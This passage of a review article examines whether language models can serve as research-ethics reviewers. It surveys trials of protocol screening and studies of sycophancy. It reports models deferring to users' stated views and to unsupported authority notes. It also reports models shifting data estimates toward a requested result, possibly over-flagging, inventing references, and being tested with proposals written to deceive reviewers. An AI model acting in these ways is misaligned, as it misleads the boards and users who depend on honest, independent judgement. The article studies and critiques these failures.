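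All ten model reports covered the three issues that both ethicists raised. Together, the reports covered ten of the ethicists' twelve issues, but an average report from either model covered about six. That falls between the two ethicists, who raised five and ten.

The instructions may have helped the models by suggesting categories to consider. Three of these, consent, privacy and vulnerable populations, account for three of the four issues that every model report raised. A model could raise all three about almost any study of children without reading closely. This makes the unanimous findings less impressive, though it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the ethicists worked from a similar list. The models didn't simply repeat the list, since it also included conflicts of interest, which only one of the ten reports mentioned, and fair selection of subjects, which Claude never raised.

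Neither model's reports addressed the environmental impact of the AI tools or whether the study involved human subjects at all. The second omission matters more. One ethicist observed that collecting public videos, without contacting anyone or gathering private information, might not count as research on human subjects. If it doesn't, the Common Rule's consent requirement doesn't apply, yet all ten reports discussed whether the researchers could justify going without consent. A screener that sorts studies by the kind of review they need would have to determine this first. But the instructions never mentioned regulatory status, and a model might well answer the question correctly if asked directly.

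The institution's own IRB had approved the original study as exempt after its staff checked that precautions were in place, but each model report raised between six and nine concerns. The ethicists also had many concerns, and Hey and colleagues argue that boards concentrate on regulatory compliance and often neglect wider ethical questions. The IRB's approval therefore doesn't show that the models were over-flagging (demanding revision of a study that was sound as submitted).

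The trial can't measure over-flagging because it includes no second proposal with fewer problems. Both models averaged 7.6 issues per report, and eight was the most common number for each. Hey and colleagues suspect that this regularity reflects the usual length of a chatbot's answer more than the proposal. They also point out that a good review of a sound study might list no issues. A model that lists eight issues for every proposal would catch many real problems, but a board couldn't use the length of its list to tell a dangerous study from a harmless one.

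A model's reports varied even when it reviewed the same text again. Any two reports by the same model shared about 28% to 40% of their distinct words. They were much more alike on a measure that gives more weight to distinctive words, scoring 0.74 to 0.83 out of 1. The issues they raised also varied, with GPT-4o mentioning harm to the community in three reports but not in two others.

This variation complicates any test of framing. If a model raises a concern about the plain version of a protocol but omits it after the investigator softens the wording, the new wording may not have caused the omission. A researcher first has to measure how often the model changes its verdict when given identical text again. Hey and colleagues didn't ask for verdicts, so their results give only a rough idea of how high that rate might be.

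Hey and colleagues conclude that researchers could start benefiting from such reviews immediately, especially while a study is still taking shape. That seems reasonable if the model only advises, since investigators can ignore concerns that don't apply. They judge the risk that junior researchers will stop thinking about ethics for themselves to be small, because researchers currently do so little of it. But the trial, which they call exploratory, covers only one proposal, from a group that one of them leads. It offers much less support for using a model to screen proposals, because a problem the model misses could fail to reach the board.

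### Checking documents against a standard

A participant information sheet tells people what a study involves before they decide whether to join. Checking a sheet against regulators' published content standards is similar to proofreading. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on this task, using the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. The models processed six clinical trial applications using 32 standard queries, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers.

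Claude was the most accurate, found the most departures from the guidance and invented the least. The reviewers rated 77.6% of its answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. It was also the fastest, averaging about 7 minutes, compared with 14 for ChatGPT and 23 for Copilot. The test used only six applications, so the ranking may not hold for other trials, and newer versions have since replaced these models.

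Fixed queries offer some protection against persuasive writing because they determine what the model has to look for. If the model has to check whether the sheet names someone to contact with a complaint, a confident tone can't make up for a missing name. Wording could influence the answer more if the model had to judge whether the sheet explains the risks fairly. A sheet can also meet every standard while the study remains unacceptable. The researcher who wants to withhold pain relief from adolescents for four hours should still be refused approval, even if she discloses this clearly in an excellent information sheet.

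In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested an even more basic ability, whether a model can accurately report what a protocol contains. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o a mock Japanese protocol and consent form, with customised instructions for extracting the study's aims and background, its design, and its risks and benefits for participants. Each model attempted each task ten times, and one assessor compared the results with the original documents.

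GPT-4 and GPT-4o described the design, risks and benefits accurately every time. On the aims and background, GPT-4 was fully accurate in three of ten attempts and GPT-4o in eight, and the rest were partly accurate. In one error, "trastuzumab BS" was shortened to "trastuzumab". "BS" marks a biosimilar, a close copy of the original cancer drug, so the summary named a different product. Both models also had difficulty with complex PDF files and with text stored as images.

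Fukataki and colleagues compared their customised instructions with an ordinary prompt. With the customised instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits, closer follow-up and a wider choice of treatment, in all ten attempts. It listed three to eight benefits with the ordinary prompt, 5.3 on average. The additions included cost-effective treatment, a better quality of life, compensation for health risks and protection of personal information.

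Compensation is a remedy for participants whom the study harms, and data protection guards against a risk that the study creates, so neither is really a benefit. A board has to weigh risks against benefits, so a summary that counts safeguards as benefits makes a study look better than it is, even if the investigator isn't trying to persuade anyone. More precise instructions did remove the extra items, but the trial had only one assessor and one set of mock documents.

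An accurate summary can still repeat a euphemism from the original document. To score well, a summary had to convey the original's meaning and intent, and one that repeated the phrase "brief analgesic deferral" would fully meet that standard. Fukataki and colleagues say they didn't test whether a model can judge a study against review criteria, and they leave that for a later phase of their project.

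*Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that uses GPT-4 and retrieval to check whether clinical trial consent forms permit further use of participants' data. Most of the team work at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. The answer depends on what a form says, so the task differs considerably from deciding whether a study is acceptable. Searches found no 2026 trial in which a model reviews whole protocols for ethical problems.

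### Proposals designed to hide a problem

Grohmann's test of EthicAlly comes closest to testing persuasion, because its 25 invented proposals were meant to deceive. Grohmann gave GPT-4o a research setting and an ethical problem, and told it to write a proposal that hid the problem "like someone is actually trying to deceive their REC" (research ethics committee). Some proposals contained simple oversights, such as not providing information in the participants' languages. Others concealed scientific racism, research meant to restrict women's reproductive rights, or conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity.

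EthicAlly detected every attempt at deception. Its responses to some of the prejudiced proposals were so strongly worded that Grohmann added an instruction to keep its language professional. It also gave the surgeon's plan to interview his own patients the highest risk score, 5 out of 5, even though the protocol contained assurances. This is encouraging evidence that a model can recognize risks despite reassuring text.

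EthicAlly's only miss was a proposal to encourage homeless people to take up paid work. Grohmann saw it as an attempt to make people conform to a social norm, but EthicAlly at first considered it benign. Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would have agreed with EthicAlly. "Accuracy" in these trials usually means agreement with one person's view of what is wrong. The two ethicists who reviewed the Sephora proposal shared only three of their twelve concerns, and human boards often disagree too.

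In another case, EthicAlly accepted an argument for departing from the usual rules. The invented study followed undocumented migrants who were hiding from police at a European Union border. The researcher explained that written consent forms could endanger the migrants by proving they had talked to foreign researchers. EthicAlly agreed to spoken consent through interpreters and recommended checking several times that participants were still willing. A reviewer that applied its checklist mechanically would have required signatures and made the study more dangerous.

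But the test doesn't show whether EthicAlly accepted the reason because it was good or would have accepted any reason. Grohmann could have checked by having the researcher give a different reason for wanting spoken consent, such as that paperwork makes participants suspicious or that earlier teams had always done it that way. If EthicAlly had accepted those reasons too, investigators could exploit its flexibility.

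The success rate is also less informative than it looks. With one miss in 25, the true miss rate for similar proposals could plausibly be as high as one in five. Every proposal had a planted problem, so a tool that flagged everything would have done just as well. EthicAlly's reports also raise many issues. The one on the surgeon's study lists six numbered concerns and several missing documents, and a report that long has a good chance of including the problem the tester planted.

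The disguises may also have been easy to see through. GPT-4o wrote them apparently without knowing how EthicAlly would respond, whereas a real investigator could keep rewording a draft in response to its criticism. Grohmann cites a similar concern from Nickel, who warned in 2024 that people might use machine-learning tools to find wording that avoids being flagged. Grohmann describes EthicAlly as relatively robust to such attempts so far, and wants it tested against more sophisticated ones.

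The most important gap for the question of framing is that none of the disguised proposals had a plain version for comparison. EthicAlly might have condemned the plain version of a proposal but expressed only moderate concern about the disguised one, and Grohmann would still have counted the problem as found. Searches up to October 2026 found no experiment that gives a model several versions of the same ethics application that differ only in confidence, wording or claimed precedents.

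### From a list of concerns to a verdict

A model can identify a problem in a study and still recommend a change too small to fix it. Suppose an AI reviewer mentions untreated pain in adolescents in its reviews of both the plain and euphemistic versions of the pain study. A trial that counts concerns would score both reviews as successes. But the reviewer might recommend rejecting the plain version, and for the euphemistic one only ask the researcher to "explain the deferral more clearly in the consent form". The euphemism would then have changed a rejection into a minor correction without affecting the detection rate.

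EthicAlly's risk score is the closest thing to a verdict in any of these trials. In Grohmann's original instructions, a 5 meant that a study might not be approvable without substantial redesign, and a 2 meant that it raised some concerns that the researcher could easily address. If a change of wording lowered a study's score from 5 to 2, that would be strong evidence of a framing effect. But Grohmann's test counted only whether EthicAlly had identified the planted problem.

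To reach a verdict, a reviewer also has to weigh issues that it could simply list otherwise. It has to decide whether the knowledge is worth the remaining risk and whether a proposed safeguard is good enough. Confident justification would probably influence these judgments most, because an assertion that the benefits "clearly outweigh" the risks supplies the comparison the reviewer is supposed to make. Hey and colleagues included the balance of risk and benefit among their suggested categories, but neither they nor Fukataki and colleagues asked a model to approve or reject a study.

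A model's list of concerns can also stay the same because the model doesn't respond to safeguards. For example, a model that always flags research on minors would flag all five versions of the pain study, including the one with rescue medication. To rule this out, a trial would have to add a real safeguard to some protocols and check whether the model's assessment becomes more favorable. The border study shows that EthicAlly can take account of a justified change in procedure, but it is a single case with no comparison.

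The Animals in Science Committee's *Generative AI in animals in science* (2026), a letter advising a British government minister, lists an initial harm-benefit analysis among the possible uses of AI in licensing animal research, along with searches for similar studies and past licences. The committee doesn't endorse any of these uses and recommends further investigation. It warns that language models have a "notorious tendency to tell the user what they want to hear", sometimes by inventing plausible references, and that one false reference could have disastrous consequences if it helped to justify a licence.

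This suggests that a claimed precedent could become more persuasive than the investigator intended. If a protocol says that similar studies have gone ahead and the reviewer asks a model to confirm it, the model might supply a convincing reference to a study that doesn't exist. The Animals in Science Committee cites a ranking in which the most reliable models hallucinated in about 1 in 200 responses and the least reliable in almost a third. Those rates come from a general test, so they show that models vary widely but don't predict how often any of them would invent a precedent.

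Newer models probably miss fewer problems in a plainly written protocol. GPT-4o was much better than GPT-4 at describing a study's aims, and Grohmann attributes part of EthicAlly's advantage over the models in the 2024 studies to technical progress. Resistance to persuasion may not improve at the same rate. A model that understands arguments better could be quicker to see that "brief analgesic deferral" means leaving children in pain, but it could also be persuaded by a sophisticated justification that a weaker model would ignore.

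## Experiments in which the user or an authority states the answer

In the trials on protocols, nobody told the model which verdict to reach. An investigator comes close to doing so when she writes "This procedure is clearly safe", and if she adds "Approved at three universities", she also reports that others have already reached the verdict she wants. Researchers have tested both kinds of pressure on language models, but with quiz questions, personal dilemmas and short moral stories instead of ethics applications.

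### Why training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is usually attributed to the way developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If people sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with them, the reward model gives higher scores to agreement and the assistant learns to agree.

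Early evidence that models defer to a user's stated view dates from 2023. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, credit Perez and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration that models trained on human feedback agreed with users' political views and misconceptions more often than accuracy warranted. Sharma and colleagues then found the same tendency in several model families. According to Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, the work by Sharma and colleagues also suggested that human raters and reward models may favour an agreeable answer over an accurate correction.

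In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this incentive in datasets of human preferences that developers use for training. On 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers offered emotional validation, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred answers were also slightly more likely to avoid giving clear guidance (58% against 54%). These differences are small, but they could have a large effect on a model because training repeatedly pushes it towards whatever scores higher.

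A third habit, accepting the user's premises without challenging them, was no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. This habit would matter most in reading a protocol, and human preference doesn't seem to explain it, at least in these collections. It might come instead from the many conversations in a model's training text in which people routinely agree with each other, which Sharma and colleagues proposed as another source of sycophancy.

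Developers can increase or reduce sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites documentation of the April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o over sycophancy, and of a reward signal designed to discourage it. Findings about one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

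### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception, illegal conduct or other harm. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict. If this extends to research ethics, an investigator whose AI adviser says her plan is fine may also be less willing to change it when the board objects.

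ELEPHANT divides sycophancy into more specific behaviors. On about 3,000 open-ended requests for advice, the 11 models tested validated the user's feelings in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of answers, compared with 21% for people, and left the user's premises unchallenged in 88%, compared with 60% for people. The gap between models and people was smallest for premises because people also accepted most of them.

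The fourth measure is the most relevant to a reviewer because it concerns verdicts. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had cleared the writer of each post. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the point of view of the other person, who was at fault. The models judged whether the writer of each version was in the wrong, and on average they cleared both writers in 48% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%.

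Like the invariance standard, this design can reveal a fault without anyone having to decide who was right. But it doesn't fully separate siding with the writer from general leniency. A model that cleared 70% of writers at random would clear both sides in 49% of pairs. The rewritten stories might also contain better excuses than the originals. Leniency and siding with the writer would both lead an AI ethics reviewer to approve bad studies, but a lenient reviewer needs a stricter standard, while one that sides with the writer needs to pay less attention to who is speaking.

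### Assertions, beliefs and convictions

*Ask Don't Tell*, an experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the closest test of a confident tone. The researchers wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medical topics, and turned each into ten versions that were not questions. Some versions stated the point flatly, while others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", or attributed the view to "the user". Some versions were negative. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two other language models graded the responses for sycophancy.

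Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Some gap is unsurprising, because a question like "Is it safe to do this?" doesn't reveal what the user thinks, so the model has little to agree with. The comparison among the non-questions is more informative because each of them expresses a view. Sycophancy rose with the user's certainty, from plain statements to beliefs to convictions. It was also higher with "I believe" than with "the user believes".

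GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the two newer models, and all of the models were more sycophantic about hobbies and relationships than about health. AISI suggests that models may have stronger safeguards on serious subjects, though wording still affected sycophancy on those subjects. The choice of grading model affected the scores more than the topic did, so the direction of these effects is probably more reliable than their size.

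AISI also tested a remedy in which one model rewrote the user's statement as a question and a second model answered the question without seeing the original. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and so did a simpler version in which the same model rephrased the statement before answering it.

A protocol consists almost entirely of assertions, so the remedy of rewriting assertions as questions would apply to nearly all of it. "This procedure is clearly safe" would become "Is this procedure safe?", which removes the assurance. But careless rewriting could also remove facts the reviewer needs, such as "Any patient who asks for pain relief will receive it at once." A rewriting model would have to separate claims about how good the study is from statements of what will happen in it, a task that AISI's short prompts didn't require.

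### Mild approval moves ratings more than strong approval

Zhou and colleagues measured moral ratings, which are closer to a board's verdict than the agreement in advice that AISI measured. They asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate 25 short stories from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable). The stories are deliberately ambiguous, but in each one someone breaks a rule or an expectation. In one story, a financial analyst uses unapproved software for a budget report because he thinks it reduces human error.

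Each story appeared on its own and with four different remarks from the user. In the two strong remarks, the user claimed "a clear consensus" that the conduct was or wasn't acceptable, and gave it a 5 or a −5. In the two mild ones, the user saw "some justification" for the conduct and gave it a 2 or a −2. The models rated every version 33 times, so the averages largely smooth out the random variation that complicates comparisons of single answers. These are the average ratings from the full-size model:

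| Moral domain of the stories | No remark | Strong condemnation (−5) | Mild condemnation (−2) | Mild approval (+2) | Strong approval (+5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −2.35 | −3.79 | −2.06 | −0.23 | −2.03 |
| Fairness | −3.43 | −4.65 | −2.46 | −2.35 | −3.45 |
| Loyalty | −1.30 | −3.42 | −2.08 | 0.89 | −1.65 |
| Authority | 1.52 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| Liberty | −2.23 | −2.82 | −1.78 | −1.27 | −2.05 |

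(The paper prints the first loyalty figure as both 1.30 and −1.30, but only −1.30 fits the shift it reports for strong condemnation.)

Strong condemnation lowered the rating in every domain, by 0.6 to 2.1 points, while strong approval changed it by no more than 0.35. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are easier to push towards condemnation than towards approval, and suggest that safety training may make them give cautious answers more readily than permissive ones. For ethics review, this would be better than the reverse bias, because investigators would gain little by emphatically endorsing their own studies.

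Mild approval complicates the picture. In four of the five domains it raised the average rating by about one or two points, and it took the loyalty stories from disapproval to approval. Zhou and colleagues report a much weaker effect for the full-size model, but this seems to be a mistake in their calculation. They measure sycophancy as the distance by which a rating moves towards the user's:

sycophancy = |rating without the remark − user's rating| − |rating with the remark − user's rating|

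A positive value means that the model moved towards the user. Under strong approval the user's rating is 5, the top of the scale, so any rise in the model's rating must give a positive value. The average for the care stories rose from −2.35 to −2.03, which should give 0.32, but the paper reports −0.315. All five values for strong approval have the wrong sign, as if the user had said −5. The values for mild approval seem to have the same problem. The averages in the table don't depend on this formula, and they suggest that a user's mild approval can move GPT-5.4 considerably. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini shows a similar contrast, and mild approval raised its loyalty average from −1.33 to 1.59.

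In three domains, mild condemnation from the user made the full-size model more lenient, because the user's −2 was less severe than the model's own rating. Ratings of the fairness stories rose by almost a point after the user called the conduct "still not ok". An investigator might get a similar result by conceding that her study "raises some minor ethical concerns". The concession sounds candid, but it also suggests that the concerns are minor, and a reviewer that would otherwise have called them major might settle on something in between.

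Protocols usually resemble the mild remarks more than the strong ones, so these results are less reassuring than the main finding. They also seem to conflict with AISI's, where more certainty produced more agreement. Perhaps confidence increases agreement only until the claim becomes implausible. A user who says that everyone approves of breaking a rule, and gives it the highest rating, may have passed that point. But the mild remarks also mention "some justification", which the strong ones don't, so they differ in more than strength. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of a remark caused the shift. They also used only five stories in each domain, and their remarks included numerical ratings, which few investigators would write into a protocol.

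### When the user names only a goal

An investigator can put pressure on a model without stating any belief. Allen and Peterson tested this with data analysis, using made-up data for which they knew the right answer. The data covered prices at 50 hospitals, some of which merged. After the mergers, prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and were unaffected in three others. Fourteen models analysed the same data under three requests, which were to "determine whether" hospitals raise prices after merging, to "show that" they do, and to show that they do not.

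The models that did best under the neutral request tended to change their estimates most under the others. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much smaller estimates when the user wanted to show that prices hadn't risen. Allen and Peterson repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 analyses in total, and found the same pattern. They suggest that a more capable model sees more defensible ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring which result the user wants, which makes it easier for the model to reach that result.

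Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful model told to "show that" something is true could present the findings sympathetically without changing the estimates. This is their reply to the possible objection that the models were only following instructions, and it seems right for anyone who relies on the estimates. A stronger objection is that a model that fails to find the price rise under the neutral request has no correct finding to lose, so some of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and stability may come from how they measured it. Their paper is also still a draft.

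The other studies don't settle whether capability helps. Cheng and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and its sycophancy, but in the GPT-5.4 family the full-size model was somewhat more resistant than Mini. If Allen and Peterson's explanation is right, it applies to ethics review too, because weighing risks against benefits also leaves room for many defensible judgements. An investigator who asks an AI adviser to "help me show that this study meets the criteria" has given it a goal. Asking it to "find out whether this study meets the criteria" would be safer.

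A model that reviews protocols for a board can infer that the investigator wants approval, since everyone who submits a protocol does. It can infer this from the plain version of the pain study as well as from the confident one, so comparing the two would not show any leniency that comes from that knowledge.

### Kim and Flanigan's test of endorsement

Most studies of sycophancy measure only whether a model resists bad advice, but a reviewer should also accept good advice. Kim and Flanigan (2026) tried to measure both in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers, A and B. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark that supplies a "correct" label for judgements about everyday morality, duty, justice and virtue.

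The models answered each question first without a note, then with a note before it that endorsed one of the options but gave no reason. Some notes cited authorities and others cited a majority of respondents, and each kind came in three strengths. The weakest appeal to authority was "Several credible reviewers suggest that Option A is the correct answer", and in the strongest, award-winning experts called it the only correct answer. Half the notes endorsed the benchmark's answer and half endorsed the other option. Combined with three sets of instructions to the models, this made 36 versions of each question. Nine models answered every version of 3,000 questions, for a total of 972,000 responses.

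Kim and Flanigan calculated a harmful compliance rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after a misleading note, and a beneficial compliance rate, the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after a helpful note. They call the ratio of the beneficial rate to the harmful rate compliance asymmetry. A ratio well above 1 means the model accepts good advice more readily than bad, and a ratio of 1 means it accepts both equally. The table gives results for the strongest notes, with the two rates in per cent.

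| Model | Factual: harmful | Factual: beneficial | Factual: ratio | Moral: harmful | Moral: beneficial | Moral: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 20.9 | 3.26 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4 | 48.3 | 1.43 | 68.2 | 62.4 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.3 | 20.8 | 2.43 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.9 | 71.1 | 1.05 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 | 21.7 | 0.75 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 1.03 |
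| Average of all nine | 31.8 | 40.2 | 1.58 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 1.04 |

On factual questions, the models followed helpful notes more often than misleading ones, with an average ratio of 1.58. On moral questions, they followed both about equally, with a ratio of 1.04. Kim and Flanigan call this directional blindness. They argue that models can check a factual claim against existing knowledge but have no comparable reference point for a moral claim. If so, an AI ethics reviewer would follow a mistaken expert as readily as one who is right.

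The factual average is less reliable than it appears because it is the mean of nine models' ratios, and GPT-4o's 3.26 raises it considerably. Dividing the average beneficial rate by the average harmful rate gives only about 1.26. Three of the nine models had factual ratios below 1, so they followed misleading notes more readily than helpful ones even on facts.

### What a ratio near 1 can mean

A bigger problem with the moral result is that, before they saw any note, the models gave the benchmark's answer to only 50.3% of the moral questions, about what tossing a coin would achieve. No model scored above 53.4%, and GPT-4o scored 48.6%.

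This matters because the ratio can be 1 even when a model is good at telling sound moral advice from unsound advice by some standard other than the benchmark's labels. Misleading notes on correct answers and helpful notes on wrong answers both contradict what the model has just said. Suppose a model's moral answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, and it abandons an answer 37% of the time when a note contradicts it. The labels then split its answers at random into a "correct" half and a "wrong" half. The model abandons 37% of the "correct" answers after misleading notes and 37% of the "wrong" answers after helpful notes, so the ratio is 1.

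Kim and Flanigan's figures are very similar to this, with average rates of 37.1% and 36.8%. They repeat the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models initially agreed, to check whether ambiguous questions could explain the result. The ratio stays near 1, at 0.94. But the numbers of correct and wrong answers in that subset imply that the models matched the labels only about 51% of the time there too, which is no better than chance.

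The paper doesn't settle what explains that combination. The models might share a moral outlook unrelated to the benchmark's, though that would be strange for questions about everyday conduct. Something may have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan converted the benchmark into two-option questions. Or the models may have tended to choose the same letter when unsure. A was the correct answer to half the questions, so models that all favoured A would agree with each other and score 50%.

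They also checked whether the moral answers changed easily because the models were unsure of them. In the seven models whose confidence they could measure, misleading notes overturned 41% of the most confident moral answers, compared with 19% of the most confident factual ones. The notes overturned only 20% of the least confident moral answers, a lower rate than at any other confidence level. On factual questions the pattern was the reverse, as expected. This is another sign that something other than moral judgement may have produced many of the moral answers, although pooling very different models could also have distorted the figures.

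The experiment shows that an endorsement without reasons often changes models' answers, and this finding doesn't depend on the labels. On average, a strongly worded note overturned more than a third of the moral answers it contradicted. Misleading notes worked somewhat more often when they appealed to authority (about 40%) than when they appealed to the majority (34%). However, the experiment doesn't show that models ignore the direction of moral advice.

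Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its "correct" moral answers and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68%, although the same company made both, so a board that chose the cheaper model could get a very different reviewer. All nine models are now old, and developers have since replaced the generations that include the Llama models and GPT-4o. Kim and Flanigan find that more capable models resisted misleading notes better on factual questions but not on moral ones. A pattern across nine models is weak evidence about newer ones, so the percentages show that the effect can be large but don't reliably estimate how a current model would behave.

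Some of these changes may not be mistakes, since a real expert endorsement would be some evidence. Others may be noise, but Kim and Flanigan don't report how often the models changed their answers when asked the same question again without a note.

### Reasoning aloud and instructions to be independent

Kim and Flanigan tried two changes to the instructions. In the first, the models had to write one or two sentences of reasoning before they answered. Harmful compliance on moral questions rose from 37.1% to 50.7%, even though writing out reasons could have helped a model notice that the note contained none. Beneficial compliance rose almost as much. GPT-4o went from 13.1% to 34.1%. When GPT-4o could reason at any length, it abandoned 56% of its "correct" answers after misleading appeals to authority, compared with about 10% when it answered directly.

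To find out why, they had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 pieces of reasoning that ended in the misleading answer. On factual questions, about a third reached the right conclusion and then gave the wrong answer. On moral questions only 16% did, and in 82% of cases the note had influenced the reasoning itself. For example, one model's reasoning was that staying up late to help your boss is morally acceptable because it is commonly accepted at work.

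This supports Grohmann's doubts about displayed reasoning, because a board member would see an ordinary argument and might not realize that the conclusion came from the note. The labels are less of a problem here because the finding concerns how the models justified changing their answers, though classifying reasoning as "flawed" partly relies on the labels. The evidence is also limited to reasoning of one or two sentences in mostly older models. Newer models trained specifically to reason at length may behave differently.

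The second change was an instruction to evaluate each question independently and not to conform to outside consensus unless the evidence supported it. On moral questions, harmful compliance fell by more than half, to 16.3% (3.6% for GPT-4o), and beneficial compliance fell to 17.2%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the instruction suppresses good corrections along with bad ones. But if the labels on the moral questions are arbitrary, the two rates have to fall together, so the moral results can't support that conclusion. On factual questions, where the labels are not arbitrary, the instruction raised the ratio of beneficial to harmful compliance from 1.59 to 1.95, which suggests that the models became more selective.

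This result favors the instruction more than Kim and Flanigan acknowledge. The instruction is easy to add, and it made models much less likely to give way to endorsements that gave no evidence. The experiment didn't test whether it would also make a reviewer ignore real evidence, because none of the notes contained any.

### From the user's message to the investigator's protocol

In most of these experiments, the user applied the pressure. This closely resembles how an investigator would use an AI adviser, since the investigator could easily type "I am convinced that this procedure is safe", the kind of sentence AISI tested. The resemblance is weaker for a screener, because its user is the board and the investigator's assertions reach the screener only through the protocol.

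The evidence on how much this distance helps is mixed. AISI found less sycophancy when the prompt attributed a view to "the user" than when it said "I believe". But when Cheng and colleagues rewrote their prompts in the third person, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of conflicts, down from 40%, and a large Llama model didn't improve. Investigators also tend to write "we believe", and if a board member pastes the protocol into a chat window, the model may not fully distinguish the investigators' "we" from the board member.

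Kim and Flanigan's results probably apply better to claimed precedent than to confident justification. Their notes reported that other people, with authority or in large numbers, had endorsed an answer, rather than giving the user's own opinion. "Approved at three universities" is the same kind of claim. But their notes came immediately before a short question and named the exact option to choose. A sentence about earlier approvals in a long protocol is less prominent, and the reviewer has many other facts that might outweigh it.

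An investigator's assurance can also combine several kinds of pressure, since she hopes for approval and may be an expert or insist. These experiments mostly don't separate those pressures, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes prompts that do. In one, a professor says an answer is right, and in another, a professor only hopes it is. In a third, the user suggests an answer after admitting to being wrong almost every time. A model that treats assertions as evidence should discount the professor's hope and the user's guess, but one that tends to agree with people regardless of evidence might follow both.

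The board can also pressure the model. If a coordinator asks it to "confirm that this study is minimal risk", the request contains the answer, regardless of what is in the protocol. A chair who introduces a sound study as "clearly unacceptable" might likewise get a list of objections to it, since strong condemnation moved all three GPT-5.4 models. A board that uses a screener should therefore ask neutral questions and keep its first impressions out of the prompt.

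An AI reviewer can probably resist false factual claims in a protocol more easily than opinions about whether the study's benefits justify its risks. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, the models that knew more facts were better at resisting misleading notes about facts. If an investigator wrongly states that a drug has no known interactions, a well-informed model can check this against what it knows. But when she writes that the benefits "clearly outweigh" the risks, the model has to weigh them itself, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a moderate opinion can shift that kind of judgement by a point or two on an eleven-point scale.

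These experiments also don't test whether a model responds more to real safeguards than to a bare assurance, as a good reviewer must. Kim and Flanigan's helpful and misleading notes were worded identically except for the letter they endorsed, so a model could tell them apart only if it already knew the answer. A protocol can also contain real safeguards, such as the rescue medication in the pain study.

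## Experiments in which the same conduct is described differently

An investigator who writes "brief analgesic deferral" is describing the pain study's procedure in milder words, without claiming that the study is safe or that anyone has approved it. To measure the effect, a researcher could ask a model to judge the same conduct twice, described once in plain terms and once in euphemisms. Searches up to October 2026 found no such experiment involving protocols or any other moral or risk judgement. Any view of how euphemism affects an AI ethics reviewer is therefore an inference from experiments that changed other features of a description, such as the narrator, the stated emotion or a single letter.

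### Small edits and changes of narrator

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used for ELEPHANT, choosing posts from early 2025 so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault, or asked for more information. These four models made 129,156 judgements of the rewritten posts.

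Three of the rewrites were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view and retold the story without Reddit's slang, either in the first person or about "the main person". The other six added a sentence meant to push the verdict for or against the narrator.

The table shows how often each kind of rewrite caused a flip, meaning a verdict different from the one the model gave most often in three readings of the original. The last column shows the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its verdict on identical text, measured here as the share of posts on which the three readings did not all agree.

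| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive sentences | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
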